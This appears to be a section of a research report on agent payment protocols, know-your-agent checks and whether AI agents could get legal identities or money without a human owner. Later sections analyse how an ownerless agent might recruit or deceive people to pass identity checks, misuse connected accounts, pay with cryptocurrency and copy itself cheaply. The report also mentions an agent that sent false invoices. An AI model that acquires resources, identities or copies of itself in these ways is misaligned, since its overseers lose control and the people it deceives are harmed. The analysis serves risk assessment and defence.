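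The card networks are building similar records into their own programmes. Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 as part of its Agent Pay programme. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it links a consumer's identity, their instructions and the transaction's outcome in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard developed it with Google to be compatible with AP2. Visa's protocol lets merchants link a registered agent to a consumer's identity.

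In both programmes, the bank that issued the card has already identified the cardholder. A disputed payment would presumably go through the usual chargeback process, in which the bank can reverse the charge and the merchant can contest the reversal with evidence that the customer agreed to pay. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but it is less clear what happens when the cardholder authorised the agent and the agent exceeded its limits.

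OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol is simpler. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and when she approves an order, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a token. The protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the token to one use, one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. OpenAI must also include at least one fraud signal, such as a score for the risk that someone is testing stolen cards. Stripe calls its version a Shared Payment Token, and Forkast reports that consumers can revoke it at any time.

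The request has no field for the buyer's signature, so the merchant largely relies on OpenAI to confirm that she approved the purchase. The merchant also takes on most of the risk. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its processor still handle refunds and chargebacks, and OpenAI is not the "merchant of record", the business formally responsible for the sale.

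| Scheme | Whose identity someone has checked | What is signed | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, through her bank; agent companies may be on trusted lists | The checkout, by the shop; the mandate, by the user or a listed agent company; the final order, by the agent if the user is absent | Whoever the payment network's rules assign it to, with the mandates as evidence |
| Card networks | The cardholder, through the issuing bank; the agent may be registered | A record of instructions and outcome (Mastercard); the agent's web requests (Visa) | Presumably the merchant or the bank, under chargeback rules, unless the evidence points to the cardholder |
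| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The cardholder, through the issuing bank; she also has an account with the agent's provider | OpenAI can sign its request; the buyer signs nothing | Usually the merchant, which handles refunds and chargebacks with its processor |

All three are still developing. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agent payments, describes AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The alliance is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The version of AP2 that Google released that month added support for payments made while the user is absent, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

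OpenAI has partly retreated from checkout inside ChatGPT. Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, a page from a payments vendor, says OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants on Shopify had adopted it. OpenAI now recommends that most developers send buyers to the merchant's own website, where buyers who delegated the shopping to an agent still make the payment themselves. It is also testing an embedded checkout with selected marketplaces.

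More standards are in development. EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, took comments until 30 September on a draft framework for a shared record of what consumers have authorised. Nobody has to adopt it yet. In October, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were writing their own standard.

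### Personal agents and connected accounts

Consumers are already using agents without waiting for these standards. Meta's personal agent, Muse, and OpenAI's, Dots, act through accounts that their users connect. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) cites Meta's statements that 10 million people had downloaded the Muse app in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use and that purchases averaged over $200.

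Connecting an account can give an agent much more freedom than a mandate to buy one pair of shoes. The user logs in once, and the agent can do whatever that connection allows until she disconnects it. A connected email account is especially powerful because many sites send sign-up links and password resets there, so the agent may be able to open new accounts in her name without facing another check. Unless the agent identifies itself as an agent, a shop may see only an existing customer placing an order.

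In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

### Did an agent really pass KYC?

In April 2026, a San Francisco company called Meow launched a business banking service for AI agents, which it calls the first financial infrastructure built for them. According to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*, an agent given a single typed instruction can form a company, get its tax number, apply for an account, complete the KYC checks, issue cards and pay contractors.

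"Complete" almost certainly means that the agent filled in the forms, not that it was the customer whose identity Meow checked, because software can't be a bank's customer under US rules. The customer would be the new company, with at least one human behind it. The announcement, as reported, leaves out who supplied that person's documents and whether the person had to appear on camera.

People also keep some control after authorising an agent. By default, Meow's agents "cannot move money unilaterally". The service has transfer limits, two-factor authentication and a process for approving payments, and it hides account numbers from the agent. An owner could presumably relax some of these settings, but would still control them.

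ANNA, a British business-account provider, ran a similar test in 2025. FF News' *ANNA Money Becomes First UK Financial Institution to Prove LLM/Agent Capability* (2025) carries the company's announcement that it used an agent "as though it was a human customer" who wanted to register a business. The agent entered the details on ANNA's website, completed the logins and identity checks, paid, and submitted the application to Companies House, the UK companies register. It then confirmed that a business account was open, with a virtual card ready to use.

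A British company must have at least one human director, so that application had to name a person, and someone had to pay the fee. ANNA did not disclose whose identity it checked or whether a member of staff supplied a selfie or a login code. One executive said the test worked first time, but ANNA did not say how many times it ran it. ANNA was also testing its own website, so it had a reason to want the agent to succeed.

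In both cases, then, the agent is best seen as doing the paperwork for someone with a legal identity, much as an accountant might. This is still a real change, because opening a business account used to take a person's time and patience, and an agent may now need very little of either from a willing principal. But neither case is evidence that an agent with no principal could get an account.

### Know your agent

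A merchant or bank that accepts agents needs to know more than whose card the agent is using. Proposed checks of this kind are called "know your agent" (KYA). *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides them into five types. The table applies each type to an invented agent that buys office supplies for a small company.

| Check | What the bank or merchant asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, who operates it, and which legal person stands behind it? | Agent 17, run by a software firm for Smith Ltd |
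| Capability | What can it technically do, and with which model and tools? | It can browse shops, fill in forms and send payments |
| Authority | What may it do, and up to what limits? | It may spend $200 a week at three approved suppliers |
| Provenance | What links this action to an instruction? | A signed request for paper, a record of the order and a receipt |
| Recourse | Who can stop it, dispute its actions or put them right? | Smith's office manager can suspend it, and Smith pays valid bills |

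Gong stresses the difference between an agent's capability and its authority. The office agent is technically able to pay a fourth supplier or buy a laptop, but it is not authorised to. Tests of resource acquisition mostly measure capability, whereas a merchant deciding whether to accept an order mostly needs to know whether the agent is authorised to place it. Gong also argues that the law does not need to treat an agent as a person for any of this, because the legal person behind it remains responsible.

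He would have firms supervise agents according to risk. A small payment to an approved supplier could go through automatically, while a new supplier, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions would be referred to a human. A serious anomaly would lead to the agent's suspension. Banks already monitor accounts in a similar way, but they would also need to know which agent made each payment, because one company account might have several agents with different limits.

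Listing an agent in a register doesn't achieve much by itself. Gong cites research which found that many entries in one public register of agents were placeholders with no active agent behind them. KYA is still mostly a plan. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reported in June that the systems needed to verify an agent's identity and permissions did not yet exist at scale. EMVCo says only that it may consider KYA capabilities. In September, the payments company Ant International said it had begun working with Visa and Mastercard, through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank, on a way for networks, wallets and marketplaces to recognise one another's trusted agents.

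### What worries banks and regulators

Banks' first concern is attribution. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, said that banks will need to know who an agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). The shopper's bank can answer these questions fairly easily if she signed a mandate, but not if she gave the agent her password.

Predictability is harder to ensure. In an April 2026 note, the International Monetary Fund pointed out that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, while payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability. AP2 addresses this by having fixed code check whatever the agent chooses. This works for prices and expiry dates, but less well for judging whether a supplier is suitable or a pair of shoes is what the customer meant.

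Those cases are likely to end in disputes. Analysts at SAS, a software company, expect banks to face a surge of them, and gave the example of an agent buying a $900 toaster that nobody approved. A bank handling that complaint would need to know what the customer told the agent as well as which card the agent used. Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, said that in his experience problems with agents had always come from processes, compliance and controls, never from the technology.

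The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that AI could make markets more fragile if many firms depend on the same few providers and their systems behave alike. Agents that can pay would extend this risk to individuals' accounts, because a fault in one popular model could cause the same bad purchase in thousands of them at around the same time, even if every mandate was correctly signed.

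### The check moves to the start

Everything a delegated agent does depends on an identity check that somebody passed before the agent began, when a bank opened the account or issued the card. If the agent has a willing principal, the identity check is therefore no longer an obstacle to each new purchase. The main concerns are then whether the agent stays within its mandate and who notices if it doesn't.

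In one of the tests described earlier, an agent sent strangers false invoices using facilities that a company had given it. A narrow mandate, such as permission only to buy advertising, might have prevented this, but it would also have prevented much of the improvisation the company was testing. Someone who asks an agent to run a business has to give it fairly broad authority, so the signed limits rule out less.

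Mandates also limit what an agent buys but not how it uses the purchase. Suppose a principal authorises an agent to rent a server for up to $20 a month. The wallet company and the hosting company can confirm that the price is within the limit, but neither can tell from the mandate whether the agent will use the server to host a shop's website or run a copy of itself. If the agent paid for a year in advance, revoking the mandate would not switch the server off.

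When an agent rents a server through its principal's account, the hosting company has a customer it can contact, and that customer can ask it to close the account. This makes an agent that exceeds its mandate easier to stop than one that acquired a server with no traceable owner. But the principal has to notice and want to stop it, and a principal who set the agent up to commit fraud won't want to.

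### One person behind many agents

The most serious objection to relying on delegation is that one verified person can authorise any number of agents. Banks never designed their identity checks to limit how much activity one customer could start, because the customer's own time used to limit it.

Suppose someone runs 40 agents, each making 25 purchases a day. Checking all 1,000 purchases for ten seconds each would take her almost three hours a day. She will probably approve limits in advance and check only the exceptions, or nothing at all. She remains liable for every purchase, but she may have neither the time to supervise them nor the money to cover the losses.

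A principal with many agents is in a similar position to a company whose employees carry company cards. A large firm may have thousands of cardholders, and the law holds it responsible for much of what they do. But hiring people is slow and expensive, while a principal can start another copy of an agent in minutes. All the copies may also make the same mistake, whereas employees make different ones.

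A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit the principal's total spending. If each of the 40 agents has a $100 mandate, together they can spend $4,000 without any of them breaking a rule. An agent could also overspend by using a single mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. A wallet company that handles both payments could detect the reuse, but a shop that sees only its own sale probably couldn't.

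EMVCo's draft is partly aimed at this problem. Its shared record would let the parties to a payment look up what a consumer has authorised over time, including recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. That could stop several agents from overspending a shared budget, but the consumer could still authorise a larger budget or register more agents.

Agents may also delegate to other agents, which the person who gave the original authorisation might not know about. This is possible in principle under AP2, but the current specification doesn't cover it. Gong describes how responsibility could then run through a chain of models, wallet operators and outside services, so a firm would have to show that every significant step stayed within the original mandate.

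Banks could cap the number of agents per customer, or the total that a customer's agents may spend. Card credit limits and bank monitoring already restrict agents to some extent, since 1,000 purchases a day would look unusual on most personal accounts. But a customer can spread agents across several banks and wallets, so an overall cap would require those firms to identify the same customer and share information about her agents. This would sacrifice some of the privacy that AP2 protects by showing each party as little as possible.

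## Can an agent without a willing owner obtain another person's identity?

Delegation depends on a verified person who wants the agent to act. Some agents may have no such person, either because they run outside anyone's authority or because their owner started them and lost interest. To pass a bank's identity check, such an agent needs a legal person to stand behind the account. It could find someone who agrees to do this, pay or deceive someone who doesn't know what they are agreeing to, or misuse someone else's existing account.

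There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent recruiting an account holder entirely on its own. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from people who rent out verified accounts, from a marketplace where agents are supposed to hire humans, and from ordinary crime.

### People who lend their names knowingly

Someone might pass an identity check on an agent's behalf for money, or because they find the idea exciting. This defeats the check more thoroughly than a forgery does, because the passport is genuine, the face is live, and the bank is wrong only about who will use the account.

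People rent verified identities to automated businesses. Indicator describes a company called Inmailers, which uses AI, other automation and rented LinkedIn profiles to send up to 10,000 sales messages a month for each client. LinkedIn limits how many messages one account can send, so the company needs many accounts. Its owner says the ones it uses are ID-verified. The trade in verified accounts is older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, cite earlier research on merchants who sold phone-verified accounts in bulk and had registered a sizeable share of the Twitter accounts later flagged as spam.

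But humans ran these businesses and paid the people who supplied the accounts. Lending a social media profile is also much less risky than lending a bank account. LinkedIn can ban the lender, but a bank can close her account and report her to the police.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

When GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA in 2023, a researcher had to carry out the model's actions. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets software post tasks and pay for them directly. According to its site, it has more than 787,000 profiles. If agents were already hiring people in large numbers, one would expect to see it there.

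Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, signed up in the first weeks. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers offered himself at $20 an hour, then at $5, and heard from no one. He then applied for advertised tasks. One, which offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI startup. When he hesitated, the agent managing the task sent him ten messages within a day and emailed him at work. Another task offered 50 cents for each flyer he put up, but the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he earned nothing in two days, and every task he tried was advertising for AI startups.

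The German newspaper Die Zeit reached a harsher conclusion, according to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools. A researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data and found no completed bookings on any profile, and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. Three people who had publicly said that a bot hired them admitted that they had approached the bot themselves. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Rogers found.

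At least one odd job was completed. In March, a man returned a lobster to the sea and filmed it for a bot called Klawfman. The bot had human handlers, who told Futurism they had sent the $270 fee, but the man said he never received it.

Two audits covered the listings more broadly. Mehta and Deshkumar examined 303 listings from February and found that about a third had come through channels meant for software. People can post through those channels too, so this doesn't show that an agent chose the task. The median pay was $25. A few listings were for opening accounts or standing in for somebody else, and some of those received dozens of applications, although requesters had filled very few of the places across the site.

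YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. These appeared under just 20 names, and the labels do not prove that an AI acted alone. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Nearly a third (30.9%) asked for something that identified the individual worker. The audit did not examine what workers sent, but a worker who sees such requests every day may not find another one suspicious. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, cautions that other researchers need to repeat the early RentAHuman measurements on more platforms before anyone generalises about how common abuse is.

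The applicants were real, and they far outnumbered the agents hiring. This is somewhat reassuring about 2026 but less so about later years, because agents were in short supply, and they are easier to add than human applicants.

An ownerless agent would also have to pay the worker it hired. A lawyer who inspected the site's payment page for JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) found that it used ordinary cards and bank transfers. An agent would therefore need an account before it could hire someone to get one for it, unless the worker accepted cryptocurrency, as a few listings did.

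The same lawyer worries that an agent could split a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks for workers who never see the whole project. Identity checks are harder to split up because a full check requires the same person to show a document and their face. Whoever passes the check therefore generally knows that they are opening an account, although the agent could still deceive them about who it is for and why.

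### What the figures on money mules imply

Criminals, like an ownerless agent, need accounts in other people's names, because they can't put stolen money into their own. They recruit money mules, who let others move money through their accounts, sometimes for a fee and sometimes because they think it is a job. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, police in 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that firms had closed the accounts of 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023, but had reported only 37% of them to the country's shared fraud database. Another bank might have accepted any of the remaining 122,000 or so without knowing they had been mules.

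These figures count only mules who were caught, so they can't give a success rate. They show that recruiting real people gets past identity checks on a large scale, without forgery or AI. The European figures come to about 23 identified mules per identified recruiter. Recruiters are presumably harder to catch, so this is a poor measure of how many mules one recruiter handles. But a human recruiter has limited time, while an agent can hold thousands of conversations at once for very little money.

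How much that helps the agent depends on what people do with the requests. Suppose that one person in 1,000 agrees to open an account, five in 1,000 report the request to the marketplace, and the rest ignore it. Of the requests that lead to anything, one in six leads to an acceptance. If the marketplace shuts the agent out at the first report, the agent has a one in six chance, about 17%, of recruiting somebody before that happens. Sending messages faster doesn't improve those odds. But if the marketplace acts only on the fifth report, the chance of at least one acceptance beforehand is

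1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60, or 60%

The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that reports take effect immediately. A moderator may take a day to read a report, and an agent could send 10,000 messages in that time. Requests that take little effort to send are therefore most dangerous on sites that are slow to act on complaints or that let a banned requester come back under a new name.

### Accounts that somebody has already opened

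An agent that already has access to somebody's account doesn't need to recruit anyone. If the agent's owner gave it access to a cloud account to maintain a website, it may be able to rent a second server through that account. The hosting company would see an order from a longtime customer and have no reason to ask for a passport.

The clearest example of misuse so far is the Bottleneck Labs agent that sent false invoices through a payment account the company had given it. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a more ambiguous case, in which an account with the display name "Cursor Agent" posted seven RentAHuman listings for software and design work, apparently from inside a code editor. A coding assistant may have been outsourcing parts of its task without the developer's knowledge, or the developer may have told it to.

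Neither case involved an agent renting servers for itself, so the evidence is limited. Still, this looks like the most likely way for an agent to get an identity, because it takes the fewest steps and the number of connected accounts is growing quickly.

The bill goes to a real person, which limits the agent here. An attentive owner will notice a second server on the next statement and disconnect the agent, but an owner who has lost interest may not read the statement, and a small monthly charge could continue until the card expires.

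### Could a company hold the identity instead?

A company is a legal person, so an agent in control of one might not need a human. JURIST traces the idea to the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation that replaced its workers with machines, left its decisions to computers and bought back all its shares.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows software to control a limited liability company (LLC) that has no members. An LLC's members own it and govern it through an operating agreement, which they can write more or less as they like. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern describes a founder who forms an LLC, has it adopt an agreement to do whatever a piece of software decides, transfers the software to it and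 then resigns as its only member. With no members left, the LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement. If a court insisted on members, the founder could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both.

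Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, thinks courts would not let a company continue once its only member had gone. By Bayern's account, Scherer argues that the scheme may fit the words of the statutes but defeats their purpose. Bayern replies that the question might never reach a court, because someone who sells a house to an LLC has no right to see its operating agreement first, and it is unclear who could challenge the arrangement later. He adds that a memberless company is hard to distinguish from one whose single member has signed away any real power, and that if one state allowed such companies, others would probably recognise them. He accepts that legislatures could change the law to prevent this, that a state could seek to dissolve the company, and that the company would lose any lawsuit by default unless it had some way to hire a lawyer.

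Bayern's practical points seem stronger than Scherer's objection, at least until somebody has a reason to sue. But the scheme starts with a founder who has a legal identity and wants it to succeed. It can turn an agent with a willing owner into an agent without one, but an agent that never had an owner would still have to find a willing or gullible person to act as founder.

It would also need a bank account. American company registries ask little about who controls a company, and in March 2025 the Treasury's FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. But under the current customer due diligence rule, most companies opening a bank account must name every individual who owns 25% or more, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing or controlling the company. A memberless LLC could truthfully say that it had no owners, but it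 would have nobody to name as the person in control. In Britain, the identity checks at registration now cover the people who control a company as well as its directors.

Companies that sell services to agents tend to understate how much the paperwork depends on a human. In May 2026 a project called ClawBank said that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio LLC without direct instruction and obtained an employer number from the Internal Revenue Service, JBizNews reported. The IRS asks applicants to name a responsible individual, so a human's name is presumably on file. ClawBank's agents also have an attentive owner. Two of them later signed a contract with each other, and ClawBank's founder told Unchained that he had given them the goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something. In *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, Meow promises a company and a bank account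 within fifteen minutes, but it asks for the beneficial owner and verifies identity. It recommends that the operator's own company own all of the agent's LLC.

At least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and those of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are in force. A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager, though this rule might not apply to companies formed in other states. The bill would also attribute all assets associated with an AI to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, but that doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent has escaped its operator.

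Delaware is proposing to let AI agents run companies under supervision. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a company that an agent manages day to day. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and have one member, a person or an entity, responsible for keeping it adequately funded. Officials could suspend it, and it could not go into banking. Nay heads Norm Ai and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so they are promoting their own plan. They argue that agents will do business anyway, and that a registered company gives victims somebody to sue. An agent with no willing owner could not qualify, because its company would have no member.

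### Is every recruit a weak point for the agent?

Recruiting people may not work for an agent, mainly because each recruit is a witness, costs money and can stop it.

How useful a witness is depends on what they know and whether they are willing to talk. People whom an agent has deceived have good reason to complain once they find out. Someone who knowingly acted as a front for the agent would have to admit to a crime to report it. Others may not realise they have anything unusual to report. In the site's own data, nearly all of the listings Mehta and Deshkumar studied were labelled as coming from humans, including every one posted through a software channel. A worker in that position might tell the police about a strange client but not about a runaway AI.

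Cost is a weaker obstacle. A $25 errand costs much less than the roughly $130 a day spent running each agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment. But someone who risks prosecution will want more than $25, and the agents in that experiment earned no money to pay them.

The agent's most serious problem is that the recruit can stop it. The bank treats the money as hers because the account is in her name, so she can withdraw it, change the password or close the account. The agent has no legal standing, so it can't sue her. Criminal gangs control money mules partly by threatening violence, but such threats would be harder for software to carry out. Recruiting several people protects the agent against losing any one of them, but it also increases the number who might go to the police.

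An agent may also need a recruit's account for longer than a money launderer would. A launderer may need an account for only a few hours and can abandon it before the bank reacts. An agent that rents a server has to pay every month, which gives the bank more time to notice something odd and the recruit more time to change their mind. The mule figures therefore probably overstate how well recruitment would work for an agent that wants to keep running for years. They are a better guide for an agent that needs to pay only once, for example for a year of hosting in advance.

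## What can an agent obtain without any legal identity?

An agent that recruits somebody to open a bank account has to trust that person not to take the money. Cryptocurrency avoids this problem because anyone can hold it without opening an account or giving a name. Some companies accept it for servers and access to AI models, so an agent with no legal identity can buy some of what it needs to keep running. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much the agent is trying to obtain.

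### Money without an account holder

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. In a fraction of a second, software can pick a very large random number as the private key and calculate a public key and an address from it. To spend the money at that address, the holder signs a payment with the private key. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public record of payments, check that the signature fits the address and that the address holds enough money, but not who signed. Banks and card networks ask for government identification or business registration, but a key pair is enough to transact on a blockchain, as Xu points out in *The Agent Economy* (2026).

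If nobody else knows the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent controls the money in it more securely than it could control money in a recruit's bank account. But a new wallet is empty, so somebody must fund it or the agent must earn or steal the money. And if a fraudster tricks the agent into revealing the key, no bank will refund the loss.

An agent usually faces an identity check when it converts cryptocurrency to ordinary money, because exchanges in the United States, Britain and the EU generally have to verify their customers' identities. American employers must inspect a new employee's identity documents, so an agent can't simply join a payroll and ask for its wages in cryptocurrency. The largest cloud providers generally bill a card or bank account, whose holder a bank has already identified.

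An agent can avoid identity checks if it never needs ordinary money. Suppose a client pays it in cryptocurrency for repairing a website, and it spends the coins on a server from a hosting company that accepts them. The client may have bought the coins at an exchange, and the hosting company may sell them at one, but those exchanges check the client's and the company's documents, not the agent's. The payments stay on the public record, however, so investigators could trace them to the hosting company, which can switch off the server.

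### How x402 works

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for something on the web without opening an account. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched it in May 2025. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that nobody built.

To buy something, such as an answer from a language model, the agent first sends a request. The seller's server replies with the 402 code, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats the request. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers the answer. The payment is normally in USDC, a stablecoin designed to be worth one dollar.

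*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.6 million x402 payments, averaging 5.5 cents, over 30 days in mid-2026 on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. Cards are too expensive for payments this small. The paper gives Stripe's standard US online rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would make the fee more than five times the average payment.

### Why 138 million payments can mean little money

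Agents had made more than 138 million payments on Base by October 2026, according to a count by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, reported in Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). A Chinese account of the same data, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), puts the total across all blockchains at over 165 million payments, worth a little over $50 million. It adds that 87% of payments were for ten cents or less and the largest category was queries to AI models.

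Many of the payments are also circular. The facilitator pays the network fee, so an operator can send money round its own wallets millions of times at almost no cost, and may do so to earn rewards linked to activity. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, the money provably ended up where it started, mostly because a wallet had paid itself. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those could be a platform's internal bookkeeping for real customers, so Ling and colleagues don't call them all fake.

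The remaining 15% carried $12.8 million to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify. Using a different method, Visa and the data company Artemis found a similar total of $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing test and circular payments. But Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue. They estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

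Counting too broadly overstates how much agents pay. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers every payment in August that used the same type of signature as x402 on five blockchains. One service that has nothing to do with agents, and moves money between blockchains, accounted for 88% of that total.

It is even harder to tell how many payers were AI agents, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments and removed those that didn't look like commerce, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over about 16 months. Hodge's tests treat a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, so they may miss agents that use only one service.

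Hodge estimates that likely agents currently spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month in total. Each agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment cost about $130 a day to run, so that sum would keep between one and three of them running. Most of these likely agents presumably have owners who fund their wallets, so ownerless agents would spend even less.

Selling through x402 also brings in little income so far. In the month Jin and colleagues studied, 84,314 sellers received $639,049, an average of about $7.60 each. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base received $2.50 in August.

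### Who could block the payments?

Unlike AP2, x402 has no step that establishes who authorised a payment. Hodge adds that controls designed for people tend to miss these payments, because each is too small to trigger a check based on value and there are too many for anyone to review.

Still, a few companies could stop an agent from paying. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it at any address. The agent would keep its key, since nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, but it could not spend the frozen USDC. One facilitator also handled 64% of the payments on Base that Ling and colleagues studied, and it could refuse to process an agent's payments. An agent could switch to a currency with no issuer, such as bitcoin, but fewer x402 sellers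 would accept it.

Exchanges can sometimes also identify the person behind a wallet. Ling and colleagues found that three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments and got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate. If those exchanges checked their customers' identities, they know who sent that money.

### Could an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for AI agents. At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money, and can stop it by withdrawing them. At level 2, the agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. At level 3, it also sets up copies of itself on new machines faster than anyone shuts them down. At level 4, it can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, for example after a platform bans it.

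An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference means queries to the underlying model, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

Meeting this condition does not remove the identity problem. Qu and colleagues observe that a level 2 agent may still run on one host or depend on one identity-gated account, and closing that account stops the agent however much money it has. Identity checks also affect level 3 because they slow copying. If every new server requires a forged passport or a willing recruit, shutdowns can outpace new copies. An agent that needs only an email address and a few dollars can replace a lost server within minutes.

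Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for an agent on a cheap model, compared with the $130 a day in the Bottleneck Labs experiment. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to run the cheap model but not the expensive one. However, this is a single report, and the money came through a platform that probably paid an identified person.

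Their main evidence that agents can't yet support themselves is out of date. They cite a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. If a project pays $200 on success and each attempt costs $20, that increase raises the expected revenue per attempt from $5 to $82.60, turning an average loss of $15 into a profit of $62.60.

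But the index supplies the projects. A real agent has to find clients, which the Bottleneck Labs agents could not do, and then get paid. Freelance marketplaces usually ask for an identity document before they pay out. An agent that can't do the work never reaches that check, so the check will matter more as agents improve.

### Agents made of a few text files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, argues that copying an agent usually doesn't require copying its model, which would make Qu and colleagues' level 3 easier to reach. An agent built with OpenClaw, a free framework that anyone can download, runs on a model hosted by a company. It differs from other OpenClaw agents only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that hold its character and aims. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10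 megabits a second, the text files would upload in less than a tenth of a second and the weights in about nine days.

The copy needs only a small server, and the essay lists free hosting plans that would be enough. It must also pay for model queries, with money that might come from odd jobs, donations, scams or a payment card its user left connected. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses. It describes this harm as much less serious than that from a model copying its own weights, but likely to arrive sooner.

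Several readers' replies were about money. One thought an effective agent needed an expensive frontier model, and doubted that disreputable resellers could supply enough access for stolen cryptocurrency. That reader's own OpenClaw agent was also rather passive and kept asking for permission.

Another reader expected agents to spread by making many copies, each with little money. An agent with enough savings to buy 500 million tokens of model use could split the money among 100 copies, so that each could buy 5 million. If someone tricked one copy out of its wallet, the other 99 would remain. The same reader warned against shutting down most of the copies but not all, because the survivors would be the hardest to remove, as with bacteria that survive antibiotics.

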